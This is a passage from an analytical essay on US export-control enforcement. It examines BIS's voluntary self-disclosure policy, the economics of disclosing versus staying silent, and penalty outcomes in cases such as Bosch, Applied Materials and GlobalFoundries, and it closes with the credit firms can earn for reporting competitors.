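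BIS justifies this partly by arguing that silence can do harm, because the government may be able to limit the damage in ways a company cannot. That argument is weaker when a firm discovers a three-year-old sale of servers that the buyer installed long ago.

It is unclear whether deliberate non-disclosure can by itself make a case egregious, apparently because of a drafting error. Under the guidelines, the director is to give substantial weight to factors A to D when deciding whether a case is egregious, with particular emphasis on A, B and C. The same passage labels factor D "individual characteristics", which was correct until 2024, when BIS made deliberate non-disclosure factor D and moved individual characteristics to factor E. Non-disclosure therefore carries substantial weight only if the letter takes precedence over the outdated label.

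OEE can also reach the same result by arguing that a silent firm was concealing its conduct. This argument became available when BIS added the new factor and deleted the old note about concealment, which belongs to factor A. The guidelines still describe concealment as a deliberate effort to hide something in order to mislead, so not filing may not qualify. OEE would have a much stronger case against a firm that found the violation and then altered its shipping records.

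### How OEE could prove that a firm knew

BIS hasn't described how it would prove a deliberate decision, but most of the evidence would probably come from the firm. In the server maker's case, OEE could ask for the support engineer's repair ticket, the compliance officer's reply and the minutes of any meeting where managers discussed the Shenzhen address. An unsent draft disclosure would be especially damaging. Communications with lawyers are often privileged, but the underlying facts are not, and exporters have to keep transaction records for five years.

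The firm's later actions can also show that it noticed the problem. If it closed the distributor's account two days after the repair request and told its sales staff not to ask why, it will struggle to argue otherwise. Former employees may remember the discussion, and the distributor may hand over its side of the correspondence to improve its own position.

It is easier to show that the firm knew about a possible violation than that it chose not to disclose it. Section 764.5 calls for the first notice "as soon as possible" after discovery but doesn't specify a number of days. If OEE searches the firm's offices six weeks after the repair request, the firm can plausibly say that it was still investigating. That explanation would be hard to believe after two years, with the internal file marked closed. A delay of six months could be argued either way.

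OEE doesn't have to convince a judge unless the firm refuses to settle. In negotiations, it only needs enough evidence to make the firm prefer a higher penalty to litigation.

A thorough compliance programme produces records that would prove a firm's silence was deliberate, while a firm that avoids looking for violations has fewer such records. OEE also penalises weak programmes, but a company would probably find it easier to defend a poor audit schedule than its failure to act on an audit report that its general counsel had read.

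### The decision as an inequality

If a firm minds only about money, it should disclose when

**D + c < q × N**

A firm that discloses expects to pay a penalty D plus side costs c, such as legal fees, the internal review and any lawsuits that follow. A firm that stays silent expects to pay qN, where q is the probability of detection and N is the average penalty if the government finds out. Disclosure is cheaper when q is above the break-even probability, (D + c) ÷ N.

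Suppose a company sold $10 million of AI servers without the required licence. The statutory maximum penalty is $20 million. Assume that OEE starts at the top of each range and makes no other adjustments, and that disclosing brings $1 million in side costs. If the case is not egregious, the company would pay a penalty of $5 million if it discloses and $10 million if OEE catches it. The break-even probability of being caught is ($5 million + $1 million) ÷ $10 million, or 60%.

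Even with no side costs, the figure would be 50%. Halving the penalty alone therefore persuades only firms that think they will probably be caught. To persuade other firms, BIS has to lower D further or raise N, and the policy on silence raises N.

The table shows how the penalty changes with OEE's treatment of the case. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and "old scale" means the guidelines before September 2024.

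| Case | Cost of disclosing (D + c) | Penalty if caught silent (N) | Break-even q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not egregious either way | 5 + 1 | 10 | 60% |
| OEE adds half to the penalty for silence | 5 + 1 | 15 | 40% |
| Silence makes the case egregious | 5 + 1 | 20 | 30% |
| Egregious either way | 10 + 1 | 20 | 55% |
| No fine after disclosure; egregious if silent | 0 + 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Old scale, not egregious either way | 0.125 + 1 | 0.25 | Over 100% |
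| Old scale, silence makes the case egregious | 0.125 + 1 | 20 | About 6% |

When silence moves the case to the egregious penalty scale, the break-even probability of discovery falls from 60% to 30%. A firm that thinks it has a 40% chance of discovery should then disclose, although it would otherwise have stayed silent.

The policy on silence has much less effect if the sale was already egregious, even though BIS most wants to hear about those cases. The break-even figure is then 55%, because disclosing costs more and N cannot go above $20 million, which leaves BIS less room to punish silence. The policy still has some effect if OEE would have started below the maximum and goes up to it because the firm stayed silent.

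Under the old scale, if a case was not egregious whether or not the firm disclosed it, the $1 million in side costs alone was four times the largest base penalty. On these assumptions, a firm that cared only about money would never have disclosed such a case. Lifting the caps corrected that. But a firm that expected silence to make its case egregious had more reason to disclose under the old scale, because it could be fairly confident of paying a penalty of no more than $125,000, a near-guarantee that BIS gave up when it lifted the caps. Its break-even probability was about 6%, compared with 30% now.

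OEE can still offer similar terms in an individual case by closing it without a fine, but a firm can't count on this when it decides whether to file. If its lawyers think no fine and a $5 million fine are equally likely, the expected fine is $2.5 million, and the break-even probability in the tipping case drops to 17.5%. A cautious board would probably plan for $5 million, so the chance of leniency would do little to persuade it to file.

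#### What the sum leaves out

Some costs of being caught are hard to quantify. BIS can bar a firm from exporting, which could cost a server maker far more than $20 million and raises N well above the figures in the table. A firm that was caught would also have legal bills, perhaps larger than if it had disclosed. Both costs favour disclosure, as does any dislike of risk.

Criminal liability raises both D and N. A company that discloses to the Justice Department must give up its gains from the sale, so D rises by the profit. If the company stays silent and prosecutors find out, N includes a criminal fine. Managers may weigh the choice differently, since an individual can face up to 20 years in prison, which the company's savings would not offset.

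The firm might also keep quiet while the probability is 5%, then disclose when a journalist calls and the probability jumps to 90%. Section 764.5 can allow this, although OEE could still hold the delay against the firm. Prosecutors are stricter. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First “Near-Miss” Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026) describes how the networking company Extreme Networks lost its chance of a declination because it disclosed when press coverage was imminent. It still got a non-prosecution agreement, so disclosing late still helped.

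### Why fewer agents mean fewer disclosures

The law and economics scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell worked out the theory behind schemes like this in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). In their model, a violator who does not report faces a penalty of N with probability q, and so expects to pay q × N. The government offers anyone who reports a smaller but certain penalty, set just below q × N.

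Violators now do slightly better by reporting than by staying silent. They still pay about the same on average as before, so the scheme deters as many violations, but the government no longer has to spend money catching those who report. Violators who dislike risk also gain, because a known penalty replaces an uncertain one.

The right discount therefore depends on the detection probability. If a violator has a 10% chance of being caught, the penalty for those who report should be about a tenth of the penalty for those who don't. BIS halves the base penalty, which would match the model only if BIS detected about half of all violations.

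Side costs make the gap larger. In the $10 million sale, with N at $20 million, BIS can charge a discloser at most q × N minus c:

- At a detection probability of 30%, it can charge up to $5 million.
- At 10%, it can charge up to $1 million.
- At 5%, it can charge nothing.
- Below 5%, even complete forgiveness is not enough, and BIS would have to pay the firm to come forward.

Thin staffing weakens the motive to disclose because it lowers q. Fewer agents carry out fewer inspections and ask about fewer odd shipments, so a firm with something to hide has less reason to worry. Thin staffing also lowers N, because N is an average that includes cases the government hears about but never pursues. Kessler's remark that staff had more leads than they could handle suggests that such cases exist.

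For this reason, reports from firms may not make up for a shortage of agents. A firm with a serious violation discloses partly because it fears agents will find it. If BIS cut its investigators by half, it would probably get fewer such disclosures just when it needed more. Officials also make the shortage public when they ask for money. In February 2026 Peters told Congress, in testimony that exporters' lawyers can read, that the enforcement unit's resources were "spread thin".

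Kaplow and Shavell's result doesn't fit BIS perfectly, for two reasons. First, OEE investigates every disclosure of a significant violation, so a report saves less work than it does in the model. Second, violators in the model know what they have done, but a server maker deceived by its distributor may not find out for months, if ever. Field studies can test whether firms respond to the odds as the model predicts.

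#### Could higher penalties make up for it?

If BIS can't raise q, it can try to raise N. Peters asked the committee to consider this, comparing the limit of roughly $374,000 with the limit of about $1.2 million per violation under the law on arms exports. The difference matters less for large chip sales, where the applicable limit is twice the price.

In the worked example, disclosure costs the firm $6 million. If the probability of detection is 5%, disclosure saves the firm money only if N, the penalty it would face if caught without disclosing, exceeds $120 million. That is 12 times the value of the sale, and the law allows a penalty of at most twice the value.

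A bill in Congress would narrow the gap by raising the maximum penalty to $1.2 million or four times the value of the transaction (Office of Congressman Keith Self, *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement of U.S. Export*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 44–0 in April 2026 to send it to the full House (Congress Docket, *H.R. 5853*, 2025).

For the $10 million sale, the maximum would become $40 million. If silence makes the case egregious, the break-even probability would fall from 30% to 15%. If the case is egregious either way, it would fall only from 55% to 52.5%, because the penalty for disclosing would double along with the penalty for silence. The ceilings on base penalties in non-egregious cases depend on the price of the goods, not on the maximum, so they wouldn't change unless BIS rewrote its guidelines.

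A second bill might do more about detection. On the same day and by the same vote, the House Foreign Affairs Committee backed a ten-year statute of limitations for export violations, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). The usual limit for civil penalties is five years. A firm that stays silent would then have to worry for twice as long that an angry former employee will report it or that a server will be found in the wrong place, and BIS wouldn't need to hire anyone. The effect on the firm's decision depends on how many violations surface in those later years, which nobody seems to know.

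### The defence lawyers' case for caution

Lawyers who advise exporters have not welcomed all of this. Vinson & Elkins' *BIS Streamlines Voluntary Self-Disclosure Requirements* points out that the EAR contain no general obligation to report a violation, though the firm also warns clients that silence brings complications. One can reasonably object that a disclosure is not very voluntary if withholding it increases the penalty.

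BIS says it has created no new offence. Silence matters only when OEE sets a penalty for an underlying violation, so a firm that did nothing wrong has no penalty to increase. That is correct, but it does not fully answer the objection, because a firm can be civilly liable without intent. If a firm makes an honest mistake and then decides not to report it, that decision could account for more of the penalty than the mistake does.

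Mondaq's *5 Key Takeaways From BIS's Newest Voluntary Self-Disclosure Memorandum* notes that companies bear the risk of putting a violation in the wrong category. Suppose a firm sends a short report about what it thinks is a clerical error and skips the five-year review. OEE decides the violation was significant and demands the review, which turns up six more violations. It is unclear whether the firm gets credit for those six.

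BIS advises firms to use the full track when in doubt. Doing so protects the firm's credit but raises c, since the firm may pay for a five-year review over an error as minor as a typing mistake.

After BIS fined Exyte, a company that had disclosed its own violations, the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke concluded that disclosure would not spare a company a fine if the case involved major policy concerns such as Russia or semiconductors, particularly if its compliance programme was weak. The firm warned that companies may be more inclined to deal with violations internally if BIS becomes more aggressive towards those that disclose.

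The inequality partly supports that warning, since a higher D makes silence more attractive unless N or q rises too. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) finds that penalties are rising. But a general rise has no clear effect on disclosure, because if D and N both double, the firm is in much the same position as before, except that its side costs matter less. The incentive to disclose depends on how differently OEE treats firms that come forward and firms it catches.

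BIS replies that the old penalties were too small to make firms take compliance seriously, and that it still reduces penalties where the facts justify it. It can also cite the fast track and settlements without a fine as evidence that most honest firms have little to fear. BIS has the stronger argument on the caps, because a $125,000 limit on a $100 million sale gave a firm little financial reason to prevent the violation or to report it.

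BIS's case for dropping the percentages is weaker. If firms wrongly thought that the discounts were guaranteed, BIS could have kept the ranges and stated plainly that aggravating factors might cancel the discounts. It could also have promised disclosers a minimum reduction in the final penalty. The halving applies only to the base penalty, which OEE can then raise as far as the statutory maximum. Under these rules, a firm that discloses a $10 million sale of AI servers could pay anything from nothing to $20 million, so its lawyers have to estimate D from the penalties OEE has imposed on other companies.

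## What firms that disclosed and firms that kept silent have paid

BIS publishes its settlement orders, so a company's lawyers can look up what others paid. Most of the recent orders on chips and chip tools involve the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties that generally cannot receive goods covered by the EAR without a licence. The customer is often Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading contract chipmaker, which BIS put on the list in December 2020.

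Most of the figures below come from the orders of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and from its *News and Updates* (2026). Those for Exyte and Integra come from Troutman Pepper Locke, and those for Coastal PVA from Kharon (2026), a risk-data company. "None mentioned" means that the published accounts of a case don't mention a disclosure, so the company probably didn't make one.

| Company and settlement date | Conduct | Value of goods | Disclosure | Penalty | Share of value | Published remarks on disclosure |
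|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries, November 2024 | Wafers to a SMIC affiliate | $17.1m | April and November 2023 | $0.5m | 3% | "Significant reduction" for disclosing and cooperating |
| TE Connectivity, 2024 | Low-level items to parties tied to Chinese military electronics | Not given | Yes, undated | $5.8m | Unknown | Fine followed a disclosure |
| Integra, December 2024 | Transistors and related products to Russia | $6.67m | Yes, undated | $3.3m | 49% | Disclosed and cooperated |
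| Exyte, January 2026 | Chip-factory parts to SMIC | $2.8m | Yes, undated | $1.5m | 54% | Disclosed after investigating |
| Bosch, June 2026 | Sensors and software to Huawei | $72.4m | Yes, after halting sales | $36.2m | 50% | "Timely" disclosure, full cooperation |
| Seagate, April 2023 | Hard disk drives to Huawei | Not given | None mentioned | $300m | Unknown | None |
| Cadence, July 2025 | Chip-design tools to a Chinese military university | $45.3m | None mentioned | $95m | 210% | None |
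| Applied Materials, February 2026 | Chip-making machines to SMIC | $126.3m | None mentioned | $252.5m | 200% | None |
| Coastal PVA, April 2026 | Brushes used in chip-making to SMIC | Not given | None mentioned | Over $1.5m | Unknown | Executive answered a BIS inquiry |

Of the four companies that disclosed and whose goods have a known value, one paid 3% of that value and the other three paid about half, with the highest at 54%. By contrast, Cadence and Applied Materials paid about double the value of their goods.

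Seagate and TE Connectivity may be exceptions to this pattern. Seagate's fine was the largest standalone penalty in the agency's history, according to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Final Rule on Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process and Penalty Guidelines* (2024), but even a record fine can be a small share of a very large sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security summary that lists TE's fine doesn't give the value of the goods. If TE made many small shipments, it may have paid more than they were worth, because the fixed maximum of several hundred thousand dollars applies to each violation. That may also be why Cadence paid slightly more than double.

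### GlobalFoundries: a name in the wrong field

GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, makes wafers for other companies and often ships them directly to a packaging firm the customer chooses. In February 2020, a Chinese customer asked it to use SJ Semiconductor, which was then unrestricted. When staff set up the account, they entered the customer as the recipient instead of SJ.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added SJ to the Entity List in December 2020 because of its ties to SMIC. GlobalFoundries then sent SJ 74 unlicensed shipments between February 2021 and October 2022. GlobalFoundries' software checked the "sold to" and "ship to" fields against the list but found no match, because SJ's name was in the address field each time, according to BIS's *Proposed Charging Letter* (2024).

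A second customer also used SJ, and staff had entered that account correctly, so the software blocked its orders. GlobalFoundries applied for a licence, which BIS granted in August 2021. For more than a year, the company therefore sent some wafers to SJ lawfully and others unlawfully.

GlobalFoundries first disclosed the shipments on 8 April 2023, more than five months after the last one. BIS doesn't explain how the company noticed them. Applying the 2024 maximum penalty to each shipment in BIS's schedule gives about $48.5 million, so the $500,000 fine was about 1% of that amount.

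In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Imposes $500,000 Mitigated Penalty Against GlobalFoundries For 74 Shipments* (2024), John Sonderman, then OEE's director, attributed the reduction to disclosure and "extensive cooperation". But the violation was also unusually mild for an Entity List case. BIS had licensed similar shipments to the same firm, and the guidelines allow a lower penalty when a licence would probably have been granted.

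### Bosch: four years of missed warnings

Bosch sold motion sensors and car software to Huawei from September 2020 to September 2024. The sensors go into phones, wearable devices and cars. In August 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had extended its licence requirement to certain foreign-made goods for Huawei if the factory relied on equipment derived from specified American technology. Bosch's sensor production relied on such equipment, according to the BIS *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026).

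On 25 August 2020, a compliance employee in Germany told managers at the sensor subsidiary that the Huawei rule change did not affect them, provided their products were less than 25% American in content and contained none of certain controlled items. The employee had confused the 25% test, which concerns what is inside a product, with the Huawei rule, which concerned the technology and machines used to make it.

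Over the next four years, people inside and outside Bosch gave the subsidiary reasons to doubt that advice:

- **September 2020:** An outside assembly firm warned, twice, that products it had worked on might be off limits to Huawei. Purchasing staff did nothing about the second message.
- **September 2020:** A compliance colleague in the United States sent detailed questions about the production lines. A senior manager replied that the products were unaffected and that the team was too busy.
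- **February 2021:** The maker of some of the production machines asked for a signed assurance that their output would not go to Huawei. Another compliance employee gave the correct advice, but factory staff relied on the August email and signed.
- **May 2023:** An employee forwarded correct guidance to the subsidiary's leaders. One of them asked to meet the employee in person, and BIS found no evidence of any follow-up.
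- **June 2023:** A prospective supplier said that its parts could not go to Huawei without authorisation and pointed to Seagate's $300 million fine. The subsidiary's managing director decided that the supplier was unsuitable.

Bosch had more than 400,000 employees, but its American export-control team consisted mainly of two people, one of whom worked on export controls part-time. The company had set its systems to block orders from Huawei, but compliance staff in Germany, relying on the August email, kept releasing the orders.

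BIS does not say what finally led Bosch to recognise the problem. After recognising it, Bosch stopped the sales, hired outside lawyers and disclosed the matter to BIS and the Justice Department before its internal investigation was complete. It later added 66 people to its compliance staff.

The fine of $36,184,680 is almost exactly half the value of the sales, the highest base penalty the guidelines allow for a disclosed case that is not egregious. BIS acknowledged Bosch's full cooperation and remedial measures, but the final fine is no lower than that maximum. OEE may have weighed these against the ignored warnings, but it didn't publish its calculation.

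### Applied Materials: a detour through South Korea

Applied Materials, based in California, makes ion implanters, machines that embed charged atoms in silicon to change its electrical properties. It used to ship the main modules directly to SMIC from its plant in Gloucester, Massachusetts. In spring 2020, its trade staff began preparing for possible restrictions on SMIC. They planned to begin each machine in Gloucester and finish it at a subsidiary in South Korea.

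On 25 September 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security told Applied Materials by letter that it now needed a licence to send SMIC certain items, including these machines. The next day, a managing director told staff that "we need to go into hyper drive on [South] Korea", according to the bureau's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026).

Applied sought licences to ship directly from Gloucester. While it waited, it worried that SMIC would turn to foreign competitors. Losing the implanter sales would have cost it $112 million to $150 million a year, and losing all of SMIC's business more than $1 billion.

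After SMIC ordered a machine, Applied Materials partly built it in Gloucester, then sent it to South Korea with nearly all the parts needed to finish it. Workers in South Korea assembled and tested most of the modules, though they only stored some. Applied shipped 54 machines to SMIC this way between March 2021 and June 2022 and tried to ship two more. It still shipped other customers' machines from Gloucester.

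Applied's trade staff believed that the work in South Korea "substantially transformed" the machines into foreign products. They drew up a checklist, looked especially at the hours of labour, and overrode the company's block on SMIC orders whenever a shipment passed the checklist. But substantial transformation is a customs law test that doesn't appear in the EAR, and BIS concluded that the machines remained American throughout.

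BIS accepted that Applied had misunderstood the rules but still fined it $252,500,300, exactly twice the value of the goods and the most the law allows. BIS also imposed a three-year export ban, suspended as long as Applied pays on time and completes two audits of its China sales. If an audit turns up a possible violation, Applied must give BIS the relevant documents.

There is no public account of how BIS discovered the Korean route. Officials had Applied's applications for licences to sell the same kind of machine to SMIC, so they at least knew that the company wanted to keep selling to it. The quotations in the order come from internal documents that Applied produced during the investigation.

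Bosch and Applied both misread a rule, overrode their own blocks and supplied a major Chinese firm on the Entity List. Applied paid four times as much as Bosch relative to the value of the goods. Disclosure is one possible reason, but there are others. Applied had received a letter from BIS about SMIC, it changed its production process to keep supplying SMIC, and its machines make chips, while Bosch's sensors have mostly consumer uses.

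### What happened with prosecutors

In a letter of 15 June 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) also agreed to close its inquiry into Bosch and not to prosecute the company. It cited Bosch's disclosure, cooperation and reforms, and the size of the BIS fine. In return, Bosch agreed to give up $11.4 million, its pre-tax profit from the sales.

That sum did not increase the total Bosch owed, because prosecutors credited $7.8 million of Bosch's payment to BIS against it, and BIS took the remaining $3.6 million off its own fine. Bosch therefore paid $36.2 million in total, about three times its profit.

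It is hard to know how much the promise was worth. Bosch maintained that its mistakes were not wilful, and if that is right, prosecutors had no case to drop. There is no sign that Applied Materials disclosed anything, yet it said that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had also closed their investigations of it without action, according to the news aggregator Particle News.

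Bosch did gain some certainty, though. Prosecutors agreed not to investigate further, but they can reopen the matter if they learn something that changes their assessment. After so many ignored warnings, they might otherwise have spent years looking for an employee who had understood the rule and sold to Huawei anyway.

Cadence fared much worse, but its conduct was also worse. It admitted that employees of its Chinese subsidiary had knowingly transferred technology to organisations that develop supercomputers for China's military. Some of the sales went to the National University of Defense Technology under an alias. Cadence agreed with the Justice Department to forfeit $45 million, on top of its $95 million BIS fine.

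The department's letter to Bosch gave individuals no protection, in line with its policy. Morrison Foerster (2026) lists three earlier cases in which the National Security Division declined to prosecute an organisation that had disclosed: MilliporeSigma, a laboratory supplier, in May 2024; USRA, a space research association, in April 2025; and White Deer, a private equity firm, in June 2025. Prosecutors pursued individuals in those cases, but had not charged anyone over the Bosch sales when the law firm wrote in July 2026.

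### Has BIS punished deliberate silence?

BIS is not known to have applied the aggravating factor for deliberate non-disclosure in any of the cases in the table. BIS doesn't mention the factor in its order against Applied Materials or in its announcement of the Cadence settlement.

The factor would have fit Applied poorly, because the company thought its shipments were legal. The factor also could not have raised Applied's fine, which was already at the maximum.

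The Cadence case comes closer. Cadence froze sales to the account that stood in for the military university because of the connection between them, then agreed to transfer the contracts to another company linked to the university. Someone at Cadence evidently saw a problem, and the company doesn't seem to have told BIS. But the last of this conduct was around February 2021, more than two years before BIS announced in April 2023 that not disclosing would count against a firm. To apply that factor, OEE would have had to rely on Cadence's continued silence after the announcement.

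OEE may also have used the factor without saying so. In the Bosch and Applied orders, BIS describes the conduct and sets the penalty, but it doesn't explain how the aggravating and mitigating factors affected the amount. That makes the policy less useful as a deterrent. A company deciding whether to disclose can read that staying silent will increase its penalty, but it can't find a case in which BIS stated by how much.

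"Kept silent" is a loose description of the companies that didn't disclose, because some of them may not have known they had anything to report. Kharon reports that Coastal PVA had no formal export compliance procedures, and that a senior executive told BIS the company had been unaware of the licence requirement. A higher penalty for silence doesn't change the behaviour of a company like that, though it might persuade its competitors to hire a compliance officer.

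### What the comparison leaves out

The cases in the table differ in intent, in the sensitivity of the goods and in what the companies had been told beforehand, so the comparison does not establish that disclosing cuts a penalty by three-quarters. Firms that disclose may also have committed milder violations, in which case they would have paid less even if BIS had caught them.

Nearly all disclosures have ended with no action or a warning letter, according to BIS statements that Troutman Pepper Locke cites, and BIS rarely publicises those outcomes. The companies in the top half of the table are therefore a small minority of those that disclosed. A firm that estimated its penalty from these cases alone would usually overestimate it.

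The table also omits firms that kept silent and were never caught. They paid nothing, and nobody knows how many there are. The table can therefore help a firm estimate what it would pay after disclosing (D) or after being caught (N), but not the probability of detection (q).

The high share of disclosures that end without a fine is probably little reassurance for a seller of AI chips, because semiconductor cases are among the exceptions Troutman Pepper Locke warned about. A firm whose chips have reached a restricted Chinese buyer would resemble Exyte or Bosch more than the typical discloser.

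Exyte's case is the more worrying precedent for such a seller. Distributors of its Chinese subsidiary delivered 884 items to SMIC, including flowmeters and pressure transmitters, low-sensitivity goods that mostly need no licence. The German parent was several steps removed from the deliveries. It disclosed them and still paid a penalty of slightly more than half their value, because it had not realised that American rules covered sales within China. In its order, the Bureau of Industry and Security faulted the company's compliance programme for failing to address sales through local distributors.

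Suppose the AI chip seller expects to pay half the value of the sale if it discloses, as Bosch did, and twice the value if BIS catches it, as Applied did. Ignoring side costs, disclosure is cheaper only if the chance of detection is above 25%. None of the companies in the table sold advanced AI chips, so this estimate is based on cases involving other goods.

### Has silence become more expensive?

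Officials present the latest penalties as a break with the past. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026) quotes Peters complaining that companies treat fines "as a mere cost of doing business". BIS penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, according to Torres Trade Law. A summary of CSIS's findings on Newsroom America (2026) reports a smaller increase, to three times the recent average.

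Annual penalty totals are a poor guide to trends because a single case can dominate a year. Seagate paid $300 million in 2023, nearly as much as the 2025 total of $324 million. Much of the apparent surge therefore comes from starting the comparison in a year with low penalties. The 2025 total is also hard to match with BIS's announcements. From April to December 2025, the only penalty on its news page was Cadence's $95 million. The page omits some smaller settlements, but there would have to be many of them to account for the difference. The larger total may cover a different period or count penalties differently.

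The rate BIS charges is more informative than the annual total. In the Applied case, BIS showed that it would impose the maximum penalty on a company that had misread the law, without finding that anyone had set out to break it. Fisher-Owens, an export-controls lawyer whom Kharon interviewed, took the case to mean that BIS will pursue a high penalty where there is "no real mitigation". He also thought BIS believed that big companies ignore small fines. A large company considering silence now has good reason to assume it would face the maximum if BIS caught it.

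However, disclosing may have become more expensive too. GlobalFoundries paid 3% of the value of its shipments in 2024, while Exyte and Bosch paid about half the value of theirs in 2026. If a firm that BIS catches would pay double the value, disclosing for a 3% fine is worthwhile when the chance of being caught is above about 1.5%. With a 50% fine, that chance must be above 25%. If those cases were comparable, the incentive to disclose would have weakened sharply even as penalties rose.

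The GlobalFoundries and Bosch cases are not really comparable, since GlobalFoundries made one data-entry error and Bosch missed warnings for four years. Integra had also paid about half the value of its goods in December 2024, before the change of administration. Four cases are too few to show a trend, but they suggest that a chip company can't count on paying as little as GlobalFoundries did.

BIS presents the Bosch case as a reason to disclose. Peters called it "an example of the benefits of voluntary self-disclosure", and in the Department of Justice announcement he said the settlement showed that BIS was encouraging companies to report past violations. Bosch avoided a possible penalty of $144.7 million, twice the value of its sales. But another company could notice that BIS still charged Bosch the full base penalty for a disclosed case, even though Bosch cooperated fully and expanded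 its compliance staff.

Higher fines also don't show that BIS is catching more violations. The penalties imposed in 2025 and 2026 were for conduct that began between 2015 and 2021. Kharon describes a surge of enforcement in early 2026, but almost every case involved SMIC. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes BIS as appearing relatively inactive on export controls for most of the previous year and a half, with heavy staff turnover. A company that sold to SMIC might reasonably think its chances of being caught have gone up, but a company that sold AI servers to an obscure reseller has less reason to think so.

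Even the maximum fine can look affordable to a large firm. Applied's fine was twice what SMIC paid for the machines, but only about 1% of the company's $25.8 billion revenue in 2022 and about a quarter of the $1 billion or more in yearly business that Applied feared losing if SMIC bought elsewhere. The suspended export ban is probably the greater threat, since Applied earned roughly 90% of its revenue abroad.

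## Credit for reporting a competitor

A company that doesn't disclose its own violation also risks having someone else report it. In the second half of his April 2023 memo, Axelrod gave competitors a reason to do so. If a firm's tip leads to an enforcement action against someone else, OEE can count the tip as a mitigating factor in a later case against the firm. Kramer Levin's *Commerce Department to Penalize Failure to Voluntarily Self Disclose Significant Export Violations* quotes the memo as allowing this credit "even for unrelated conduct".

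Crowell & Moring (2023) illustrates the credit with a Company A that reports a Company B. Suppose A tells BIS in 2026 that B is sending restricted servers to China through a reseller, and BIS fines B. If BIS catches A misclassifying network switches in 2031, OEE can lower A's penalty because of the 2026 tip. Salamoun and Ajizadeh, of the law firm Reed Smith, saw no apparent requirement that the tip and the later case be close in time.

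These benefits date from 2016, although Mondaq's *Department of Commerce Announces Changes to Voluntary Self Disclosure Program* calls them "never-before offered". The 2023 memo mostly advertised an existing credit. While the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was rewriting its penalty guidelines in 2016, a commenter complained that companies got "little or no benefit" from passing on tips. BIS agreed and added tips to its examples of exceptional cooperation, according to its *Guidance on Charging and Penalty Determinations in Settlement of Administrative Enforcement Cases* (2016).

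The current guidelines, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 766*, contain two overlapping tests, neither of which specifies an amount of credit. Under the 2016 test, OEE considers whether the firm made "substantial voluntary efforts" to inform federal law enforcement, for example through tips that led to enforcement actions. In its September 2024 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) added a second test, under which OEE considers whether the firm disclosed other people's conduct and the disclosure led to OEE enforcement action. A tip to the FBI that ended in a prosecution would meet the first test but perhaps not the second.

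A firm that does not report a competitor's violation loses only the chance of credit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Reporting of violations* (1996), part of the EAR, provides that a person who learns of a violation "may notify" OEE. Deliberately not disclosing a violation is an aggravating factor only when the violation is the firm's own.

### What happens to a tip

In December 2026, a hypothetical server maker loses a large order in Malaysia, where advanced chips now generally need a licence. The winner promised delivery within a week, and the server maker suspects that the winner has no licence. It can call the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) hotline or fill in the bureau's *Confidential Enforcement Lead/Tip Form*, where it lists the parties, uploads any documents and states whether it has told other agencies. BIS (2026) estimates an average of 2 hours and 50 minutes per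 report across tips and self-disclosures.

A firm that reports a competitor can stay anonymous, though BIS warns that it may be unable to investigate an anonymous tip that lacks enough detail. Or the firm can give its name and ask BIS to limit who inside the agency sees it. BIS keeps the name from the public either way and says that such information is generally exempt from freedom-of-information requests. A firm that wants credit should give its name and keep a copy of what it sent, because it may have to show years later that the tip was its own.

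BIS has published little about how it screens tips. PRIA's *Report Export Rule Breakers* (2026), a summary of a BIS notice, reports that the agency plans to add questions to the tip form to help it triage tips. An analyst would presumably start with government records, such as the rival's licences and export filings. If the suspicion remains, a special agent may contact the tipper, ask the rival for its order files or request a visit to the buyer in Malaysia. The case can have the same outcomes as a self-disclosure, from no action to a criminal referral.

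The server maker may never learn what came of its report. In an older form, *Reporting Possible Violations*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told tippers that it would not reply by email, for their own protection, and that an agent would usually telephone. BIS did not promise to tell them the outcome, and it doesn't on the current form either. The confidentiality rule that protects the tipper also covers what BIS learns about the competitor.

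The tipper may not know whether it has earned any credit, since it could read about a published settlement but would probably not find out about a warning letter. It is also unclear whether a warning letter would be enough to earn credit, because the guidelines describe one both as OEE's "enforcement response" and as an alternative to an enforcement proceeding.

### What the credit is worth

The expected value of the credit to a firm that sends a tip is

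**V = t × p × R**

where t is the chance that the tip leads to an enforcement action, p is the chance that BIS later fines the tipper, and R is the amount the credit takes off that fine.

BIS has given one rough guide to p, the chance that a self-disclosure leads to a fine. In 2016 it said that about 3% had done so over the previous several years. If that rate still holds and each case is independent, a firm that files one disclosure in ten years has a 3% chance of a fine, and a firm that files 20 in that time has a 46% chance of at least one fine.

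The table uses hypothetical fines and assumes that one tip in five succeeds and that the credit takes 25% off a single later fine.

| | Small exporter with a clean record | Large exporter with many shipments |
|---|---|---|
| Self-disclosures in ten years | 1 | 20 |
| Chance of a fine (p) | 3% | 46% |
| Fine without the credit | $200,000 | $5 million |
| Reduction (R) | $50,000 | $1.25 million |
| Value once the tip has succeeded (p × R) | $1,500 | About $570,000 |
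| Value when the firm sends the tip (t × p × R) | $300 | About $114,000 |

A lawyer charging $500 an hour who spent BIS's average time on the small exporter's tip would cost about $1,400, more than four times what the credit is worth. Lew (2024) points out in *To Report Or Not To Report Others' Export Control Violations* that the credit is worth nothing to a company that doesn't export and has no plans to. Lew, a lawyer at Cravath, thinks it could serve as a "rainy day fund" for companies that export heavily, since employees often commit technical or inadvertent violations. Most such violations end without a fine to reduce, so the credit is a little less useful than Lew suggests.

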